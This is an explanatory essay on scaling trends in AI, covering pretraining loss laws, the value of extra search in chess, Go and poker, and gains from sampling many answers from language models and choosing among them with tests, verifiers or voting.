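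The mistake was easy to miss because moderate departures from the ideal model size make little difference. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The wrong exponent therefore wasted little compute at the sizes they tested, but the gap between the two rules widens as compute grows. There was also a hint in earlier work by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, who found that the best network for predicting words grew more slowly than the data, by about 1.6 times for each doubling of the data. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this disagreed with their result, though the Baidu group had been looking for the best network for a given data set rather than the best use of compute.

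The 2022 results also had flaws. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the confidence intervals from one of the three methods were implausibly narrow. A corrected fit agreed better with the other two methods, so the equal-growth rule still held. Neither this correction nor the earlier one changed the finding that more compute lowers loss.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

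By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was using extrapolation as an engineering tool. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of this. Researchers trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted

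L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here b is negative and c is a floor on the loss, which the 2020 formulas lacked. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI predicted the final loss shortly after the full run began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss matched the prediction closely.

For comparison, Rosenfeld and colleagues had predicted ImageNet results across a factor of about 128 in parameters times data. But OpenAI published its prediction along with the result, so outsiders have to trust that the company made the prediction beforehand. The prediction was also of loss, and OpenAI claimed only that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's capabilities.

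### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, news reports said that leading developers were no longer getting enough improvement from larger pretraining runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes what followed. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the last, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* presented the model as a system that chooses when to answer quickly and when to think for longer.

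Many people concluded that scaling up pretraining no longer brought worthwhile gains, partly because of GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 had trained on more data than any other model at the time, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller competitors.

Others thought that developers had run short of chips and found a less expensive way to improve their models with the ones they had. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require ten times the capacity each year, which You considered unrealistic. Training models to reason at length gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's *AI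 capabilities progress has sped up* finds that overall progress accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, which is evidence against a general slowdown.

The disappointment with GPT-4.5 was weaker evidence against the scaling trend than it seemed. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11% or less, a model can follow the trend exactly and still disappoint customers who pay much more for it. Checking whether the trend had broken would require the model's loss, which the leading closed developers had stopped publishing.

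### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further), again measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) took the data as confirmation that pretraining was still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

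Progress did slow for a time, but it had not reached its limit. At least for code, the people who called the slowdown a pause were closer to the truth than those who declared pretraining finished.

However, the chart doesn't show that the return on compute has improved, because its horizontal axis is the release date and OpenAI did not disclose the training compute. The faster fall could come from larger runs, better data or better methods. You had not expected a run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. Either OpenAI reached that scale sooner, or much of the fall came from something other than the size of the run.

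Efficiency gains can be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the factors may be quite different for leading models.

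The slow years may also have come from OpenAI's trouble making large pretraining runs work. In a July 2026 memo, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an August article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. SemiAnalysis also believes that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on base models from 2024, the time of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI's main products between 2024 and early 2026 are little evidence of what larger pretraining runs could do, because the company had built on hardly any such runs.

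## Stronger play from more search in chess, Go and poker

Game-playing programs play better when they compute for longer before each move. Programmers have measured this effect since around 1980, producing the oldest scaling trends for test-time compute.

### Looking one move further

A chess program tries out moves and replies in memory and scores the positions they lead to. Suppose it can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 1 and 2 to the program, and the replies to B lead to positions worth −3 and 5. B could lead to the best position, but the opponent would pick the reply worth −3. A guarantees at least 1, so the program plays A.

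It can reach this decision without looking at all four positions. Once it knows that A guarantees 1 and that one reply to B leads to −3, the other reply to B no longer matters. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning.

A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves. Without pruning, looking one ply further (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by 35, so there are 1,225 at two plies and about two trillion at eight. Even with pruning, each extra ply takes about five times the speed, according to *a short history of computer chess*. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?* notes that the tree's exponential growth with depth gives some reason to expect a log-linear relation between computing time and playing strength.

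### Thompson's experiments with Belle

Ken Thompson and a colleague at Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine that could only play chess, from about $20,000 worth of chips. It examined about 180,000 positions a second, compared with 5,000 for the supercomputers of the time, and looked eight or nine plies ahead. It won the world computer chess championship in 1980.

Thompson measured the value of searching deeper by having copies of Belle play each other, identical except for how many plies they searched. In his first experiment, each version played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper, starting with three plies against four. In a larger experiment, published around 1982, versions searching from four to nine plies all played each other.

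He expressed the results as Elo ratings, the scale that chess federations use. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an average score of 64%, and a lead of 250 means 81%. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which implies a gap of about 240 points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply one, a gap of about 170. Twenty games are very few, and either figure could easily be off by 100 points.

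Over the lower part of the range, each extra ply added about 250 points. This agreed with a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points, because searching one ply deeper required about two and a half doublings. Above a rating of about 2,000, each extra ply added less. Thompson and his colleague reported in 1983 that ratings at the greater depths had not grown as fast as predicted. They left any major conclusions to the reader.

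Later experiments with far more games confirmed the diminishing returns. In a 2013 test of the program Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while doubling it from two million to four million added 79.

### What the curve implied for Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It examined about 200 million positions a second, 1,100 times as many as Belle. If each extra ply requires five times the speed, that is enough to search a little over four plies deeper than Belle, to a depth of 12 to 13. In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title, a calculation he called "fake-y" but which turned out to be about right.

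The rule of 100 points per doubling of speed would have been much too optimistic. Thompson put Belle's rating at about 2,300, and Kasparov's was about 2,800, so a machine five doublings faster than Belle, or 32 times as fast, should have matched him. The 1996 version of Deep Blue was more than 500 times as fast and lost to Kasparov by four points to two. The 1997 version needed about ten doublings to close the gap, or only around 50 points per doubling, even though it also had much more chess knowledge built in.

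Thompson's curve is therefore a good early sign of Deep Blue. He measured the right input 15 years in advance, and the diminishing returns he found were real. However, the evidence for his extrapolation is his own recollection eight years after the match, and the curve applied to only one program. Hans Berliner compared his chess machine HiTech with a version stripped of most of its chess knowledge, and found that the two gained very different amounts from extra speed. Better software can also replace a great deal of search. Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, would have been rated about 3,000 on a 1997 home computer.

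### Monte Carlo tree search in Go

This kind of search did not work in Go. Adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning a chess game, but nobody could write a similar formula for Go, where even strong players find it hard to explain why one side is ahead. From 2006, programs avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many quick games from it. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a basic version. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

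1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the positions already in the tree.
2. When this leads to a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Play random or nearly random moves to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner.
4. Record the result for every position along the path.

It then plays the move it has tried most often. In the first step, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

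wins / tries + √(2 · ln(total tries) / tries)

The second term raises the score of moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose it has run 100 simulations, and one move has won 60 of 80 while another has won 10 of 20. The scores are 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09 and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries the second move next, although it has won less often. If that move keeps losing, its score soon drops and the program returns to the first.

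This approach made Go programs much stronger. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that MoGo became the first program to reach master level on the small 9×9 board. Many people assumed that every doubling of the simulations would add about the same strength. Bourki and colleagues tested this by having MoGo play against itself with twice as many simulations on one side. The table shows how often the side with more simulations won and the Elo gain this implies.

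| Simulations per move | 9×9 board | 19×19 board |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% (156 points) | 90.5% (392 points) |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% (137 points) | 84.5% (295 points) |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% (119 points) | 80.2% (243 points) |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% (78 points) | 58.5% (60 points) |

The gain shrank on both boards, and by more than four-fifths on the full-sized one. Published experiments usually used fewer simulations than real games because large experiments took a lot of computation, so they made the method look more scalable than it was. Testing a program against itself also overstates the gain, which is usually much smaller against people or other kinds of program.

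More search made MoGo worse in some positions. Bourki and colleagues set up a position with a capturing race, where each side tries to surround the other's stones first. Black had already won the race and needed to play elsewhere, as a beginner would. MoGo did so every time with 1,000 simulations per move, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. The simulated games gave a misleading picture of the race, and running more of them could not correct it.

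### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017, replaced the random games with a neural network that estimates which moves in a position are worth trying and who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how the network learned to make both estimates from games the program played against itself. The program searched before every move. Training then adjusted the network to bring its initial choice of move closer to the move selected by the search, and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next round of search stronger.

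After 40 days of training, the group entered the program in a tournament with five seconds per move. The group also entered the network alone, which played the move it ranked highest.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016) | 3,739 |
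| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points, so by the Elo formula the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The full program was the strongest Go program in the world, but without search it was slightly weaker than the version from two years earlier.

This comparison has only two points, so it shows that search mattered a great deal but not how strength grew with thinking time. It also understates search's contribution, because the network had learned its first guesses from searches during training.

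### Twenty seconds of thought in poker

Search is harder in poker because the players cannot see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a game in which only the first player sees how a coin landed. She can sell the coin or make the second player guess. A wrong guess wins her a dollar and a right one costs her a dollar. If selling earns her 50 cents when the coin is heads and costs her 50 cents when it is tails, the second player should guess tails 75% of the time. If those two prices are swapped, he should guess heads 75% of the time, although the payoffs for guessing are the same. A program that searched only the part of the game still to be played could not work out how often to guess each side.

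Poker programs therefore worked out a complete strategy in advance. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so researchers simplified the game by sorting similar hands into buckets and playing every hand in a bucket the same way. Noam Brown (not the Brown of the GPT-3 paper), who worked on these programs as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network on the podcast No Priors. The annual contest between poker programs became a race to use more buckets, from 5,000 to 30,000 to 90,000, and each year's larger program beat the previous year's.

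In 2015 Brown's group entered its program Claudico in an 80,000-hand match against four leading professionals. Brown and Sandholm (2015) report in *Claudico* that more than a million core-hours of computation went into the program. It still lost by 91 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. *DeepStack*, a paper on a rival program, quotes another source that called this a "huge margin of victory". Brown noticed that Claudico took about 10 milliseconds per decision, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes.

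He then measured how much thinking time would improve play. According to VoiceTube's transcript of *AI Won't Plateau*, his October 2024 talk, 20 seconds of thought per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He said he had at first taken the result for a bug.

In *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, Brown (2026) credits the comparison to his 2017 paper with Tuomas Sandholm and says it comes from "a medium-sized poker game". Brown and Sandholm tested three simplified versions of Texas hold'em. They compared strategies computed in advance with the same strategies plus subgame solving, in which the program works out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. They measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind. The table gives the results for their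 best-performing method at 200 buckets.

| Game | 200 buckets | 20,000 or 30,000 buckets | 200 buckets plus solving during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000) | 113.3 |

In the two flop games, solving during play reduced exploitability roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in buckets. In turn hold'em it helped more than going from 200 to 20,000 buckets, the whole measured range, which only halved exploitability. If the same power law continued, matching the table's last column would take about 180,000 times the initial 200 buckets. A figure of 100,000 times is therefore a reasonable extrapolation for that game, but it implies about a thousand times as many buckets as the largest strategy in the table.

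The true factor is probably smaller. 180,000 times 200 is 36 million, not far below the roughly 55 million distinct situations that turn hold'em has in its last round for each sequence of bets. A strategy with a separate bucket for every situation would lose nothing to the simplification, so its exploitability should be close to zero. The curve must therefore fall faster than the power law before that point. The tables also vary only the number of buckets, not the length of training. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the notes to a 2025 interview with Brown, gives a lower ratio of 1,000 to 10,000.

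In three years, Brown had scaled up the old programs by only a factor of a hundred. Poker researchers had made almost no use of thinking time. Brown and Sandholm redesigned their program around search, and in January 2017 the result, Libratus, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, as they report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. When they announced the match, the betting odds were about four to one against them. Brown told No Priors that a later six-player program cost under $150 to train and that people could have built one 20 years earlier if they had known how.

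### An exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied training and search together over a wide range, which none of these experiments did. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, runs fast on a graphics processor and works on a board of any size.

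Jones used AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones trained about 200 of them, saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and had the snapshots play each other. Jones set the top of the rating scale using an existing program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Training took about 500 hours of graphics-processor time in total.

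For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute. Each curve was flat while the programs played at random, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. Each increase in board size, such as from 7×7 to 8×8, raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Curves from the small boards predicted those for the larger ones well.

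On the rising part, a player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed the same result in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones suggested that playing Hex might amount to picking the best strategy from a pool whose size is proportional to compute, but thought the match could be a coincidence.

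All these programs had searched 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions without further training. Longer searches made them substantially stronger, and their strength again followed an S-shaped curve. Combining the two experiments showed that a program with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

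Suppose training takes a million units of compute and the search for one game takes one unit. Cutting the training tenfold saves 900,000 units but adds 14 units of search to every game, so it uses less compute overall if the program plays fewer than about 64,000 games. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. Jones's explanation was that training has to improve play in every position that might come up, while search only has to deal with the one on the board.

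In the 2024 talk, Brown rounded the exchange rate to ten for ten and applied it to games in general, though Jones had measured it only in Hex. The poker result suggests that it varies a lot. Going from 10 milliseconds to 20 seconds is a 2,000-fold increase in time, which Brown equated with 100,000 times the training. At the Hex rate, replacing that much training would take about 760,000 times the search. (The comparison is rough because the poker program may also have used more processors while it thought.)

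Later work supported the general pattern. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that these trends are power laws, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. A gain of 500 Elo points from ten times the compute multiplies those odds by about 18. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible formula to Jones's test-time results and extrapolated them accurately.

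### Why the lesson did not carry over at once to language

Search in games relies on rules of a kind that language lacks. They define every legal move and the resulting position, so a program can explore millions of continuations without mispredicting what would happen. They also determine who has won, which Monte Carlo tree search requires at the end of every simulated game and AlphaGo Zero's network learned from.

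A language model can also explore continuations, by writing different next words, but no rule determines which finished answer is best. The model's own probabilities are a poor guide because a common misconception can be more probable than the truth. MoGo's capturing race shows what can happen when a program searches longer with a faulty way of evaluating positions. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests are much closer to games because a fixed rule can check the result. Some of the first measured gains in language came from choosing among many sampled answers to such problems.

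In 2022, Brown and colleagues at Meta built Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. It used search to plan its moves, then used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. The search was still over moves on the board, where exact rules applied.

In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), Brown pointed out that developers were spending far more on training language models while the computation per answer stayed fixed. He called the methods for poker and Go "relatively domain specific" but expected huge gains if someone found a general one. His forecast was based on real scaling trends, but they all came from games, and nobody yet had a general method. OpenAI announced o1, which he helped to develop, 19 months later.

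Latent Space's notes say that this kind of reasoning could only have appeared after GPT-4. If so, someone who read Jones's paper in 2021 had a good reason to try giving language models more time to think, but couldn't have known how capable a model had to be for the extra time to help.

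## More correct answers from many samples

The simplest way to spend more computation on a question is to have a language model answer it many times. The answers differ because the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. In 2021, the year Jones published the Hex results, OpenAI released two sets of measurements showing how much repeated answers help.

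The benefit of many samples depends on coverage, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and selection, the chance of picking a right one out of the k. Coverage is much easier to raise than selection.

### Coverage and its ceiling

If each attempt has a chance p of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so coverage is about 87%. A model that is wrong on 98% of its attempts will therefore usually produce at least one correct answer in 100, but someone has to recognise that answer for it to be useful.

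On a test with many problems, coverage is the average of this formula's values for the individual problems, which can be far lower than its value at the average p. Suppose p is 0.04 for half the problems and zero for the rest. A single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average, but 100 attempts cover only 49% of the problems, and coverage can never exceed 50%, however many attempts are made.

A mixture of easy and hard problems also explains the shape of most measured curves. The table shows coverage for an invented test with four equal groups of problems, whose values of p are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

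| Attempts per problem | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

From 10 attempts onwards the relation is almost log-linear, although the chance of failing on any single problem falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average failure rate follows a power law if the number of problems with a tiny p also follows one and, under mild assumptions, only if it does. The slow improvement at large k comes almost entirely from those few very hard problems.

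### Pass rates for code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. On three example problems, a single attempt had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing. By the coverage formula, 100 attempts are almost certain to solve the first two and have a 39% chance of solving the third.

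Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one correct program. They did this instead of putting an estimated p into the formula, because errors in the estimate do not cancel out and the result tends to be too low.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects the results for smaller versions of Codex. These results allow a comparison between model size and number of attempts.

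| Parameters | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The last figure is slightly higher than the 70.2% in the original paper's summary. With 100 attempts, the smallest model in the table solved more problems than a model 40 times its size did with one. If the programs are equally long, the 100 attempts take about two and a half times as much computation per problem as the larger model's single attempt.

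These figures assume tests are available to pick the right program. Someone using Codex to complete a line of code usually has no tests, so Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when any of 100 attempts could count. Choosing one of the 100 by probability raised the single-attempt rate to 44.5%, which was only about a sixth of the gain possible with tests.

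### A model trained to check answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second model, called a verifier, to do the choosing. They tested it on GSM8K, a new collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The method has four steps:

1. Train a GPT-3 model briefly on the worked solutions to about 7,500 of the problems.
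2. Have it write 100 new solutions to each of these problems, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train the verifier on the labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
4. For a new problem, generate 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

The training in step 1 had to be brief. More passes through the data kept improving the model's single best answer, but they made its solutions too similar to one another, so coverage at 100 attempts fell.

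A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. Writing and scoring 100 solutions takes about seven times as many operations as generating one answer with the larger model, but pretraining the larger model takes about 30 times as many operations for the same text.

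Cobbe and colleagues also extended the log-linear trend for models that answer once, and calculated that reaching 80% on GSM8K through size alone would take 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. They called this a naive extrapolation and used it to argue for a different method. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a verifier. The results are not directly comparable, because that model had trained on a large set of similar problems written by GPT-3.5, and it reached 68.2% even without the verifier. The trend for size may have been accurate, but developers passed 80% by changing other inputs.

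Accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions per problem increased to 400 and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Letting the few highest-rated solutions vote on the answer gave some protection against this. MoGo had the same problem with its capturing race in Go.

### A million programs and a vote

DeepMind took sampling much further with AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated up to a million programs for each problem but submitted at most ten. They first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. That could still leave thousands, so they used a second model to generate more test inputs and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. They then submitted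 one program from each of the largest groups, on the reasoning that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

| Programs per problem | 9 billion parameters | 41 billion parameters | 41 billion, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1 million | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

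With clustering, the first two tenfold increases in the number of samples each added more than five points to the solve rate, and the last added 2.4. Li and colleagues described the relation as roughly log-linear, with a slight bend at the top, and warned that the computation required quickly becomes prohibitive. Without filtering, extra programs made no difference, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten from a thousand. Even with filtering and clustering, the solve rate stayed well below what perfect selection would have achieved. In ten simulated contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode ranked just below the middle on average.

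Many questions have no example tests but may have a short final answer that can be compared across attempts. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning 40 times and took the most common final answer. This needs no verifier or extra training. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. The best earlier result was 55%, from the largest GPT-3 with a verifier. A 20-billion-parameter model gained much less, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

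Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer will almost certainly win, although most attempts are wrong. But if one mistake turns up 35% of the time, that mistake wins instead, and more samples only make this more certain. Once the most common answer is clear, more samples don't improve the result. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples gave most of the improvement.

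### Ten thousand attempts

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage and selection on the same samples, over a much wider range of sample counts than most earlier work. They generated up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, formal proofs and contest programming. On competition mathematics, the coverage of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The best of three selection methods (voting, a model that scores answers, or both combined) improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

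To check whether lucky guesses explained the high coverage, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to grade-school problems. More than 90% used valid reasoning, so a good verifier would have had sound solutions to find. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out for the weakest models they tested, such as one with 160 million parameters whose coverage on competition mathematics rose from 0.27% to 57%.

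The most practical result concerned SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with a record of 43% for a single attempt at the time. Cheap models also made repeated attempts economical:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
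| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These comparisons favour repeated sampling because they count a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests. A developer with a newly reported bug often has no test for it yet and has to choose among the attempts some other way.

### A small model with more time against a larger one

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to run a larger model or to make more attempts with a smaller one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options on competition mathematics, using a Google model and another with about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model answered once, while the smaller one either revised its answer repeatedly or searched among partial solutions with a verifier that scored each step.

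The comparison depends on how much the developer will use the model, because a larger model costs more both to train and to run. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can spend

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual computation on each answer for the same total cost. Here R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14, this gives:

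| R | Extra computation the small model can afford per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and when use was light. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, where extra attempts helped very little, and tended to do better on harder questions when use was heavy. So for language there was no single rate for trading training compute against test-time compute, like the one Jones had measured in Hex.

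How the small model used its computation also mattered. Easy questions benefited most from revising one answer, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. Adjusting the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as a fixed method that used up to four times as much computation. However, Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count the computation this required. They also assumed that the larger model trained on the same amount of text as the smaller one. By the Chinchilla rule this is a poor use of training compute, so the comparison probably favored the small model somewhat.

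This work appeared in August 2024, a month before o1. By then, researchers had been publishing curves relating language models' accuracy to test-time compute for three years. The curves partly foreshadowed o1 because they showed the effect of test-time compute. But they mainly varied that compute through the number of separate answers, whereas o1 writes one long chain of thought and learned to do so through reinforcement learning. The curves better supported a narrower conclusion, that models could already produce many correct answers that they rarely gave on the first attempt.

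### Wrong answers that pass, and problems nobody solves

Automatic checks vary greatly in reliability. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a developer can keep sampling until one passes. Ordinary software tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. Sampling until a program passes gives a correct one 80% of the time (20 out of 25), however many samples the developer can draw. More sampling therefore can't make this model as accurate as one that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

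In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect by choosing programs with HumanEval's original tests and then grading them with a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

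Problems that take many attempts also tend to be the ones where a wrong program is mistaken for a correct one. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, more attempts can make the overall result worse. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. When a bug did more harm than a correct program did good, it was best not to use some weak models at all.

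Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems failed at least one solution known to be correct, and that the tests for about 11% of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results.

A verifier can't help if none of the samples is correct. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of older open models with little training on code, 10,000 attempts at each contest problem, and none of the eight models solved any. This doesn't prove that p was exactly zero, because a model with a p of 1 in 10,000 would still fail all 10,000 attempts 37% of the time. But the difference hardly matters on a limited budget. Better training can raise p by a factor of thousands, and matching that through sampling alone would take thousands of times as many attempts.

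### How far sampling reaches now

With a good verifier and a suitable search method, small models can do surprisingly well at mathematics. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a set of 500 competition problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1. The best search method depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so these results required tuning and may not carry over to other tasks.

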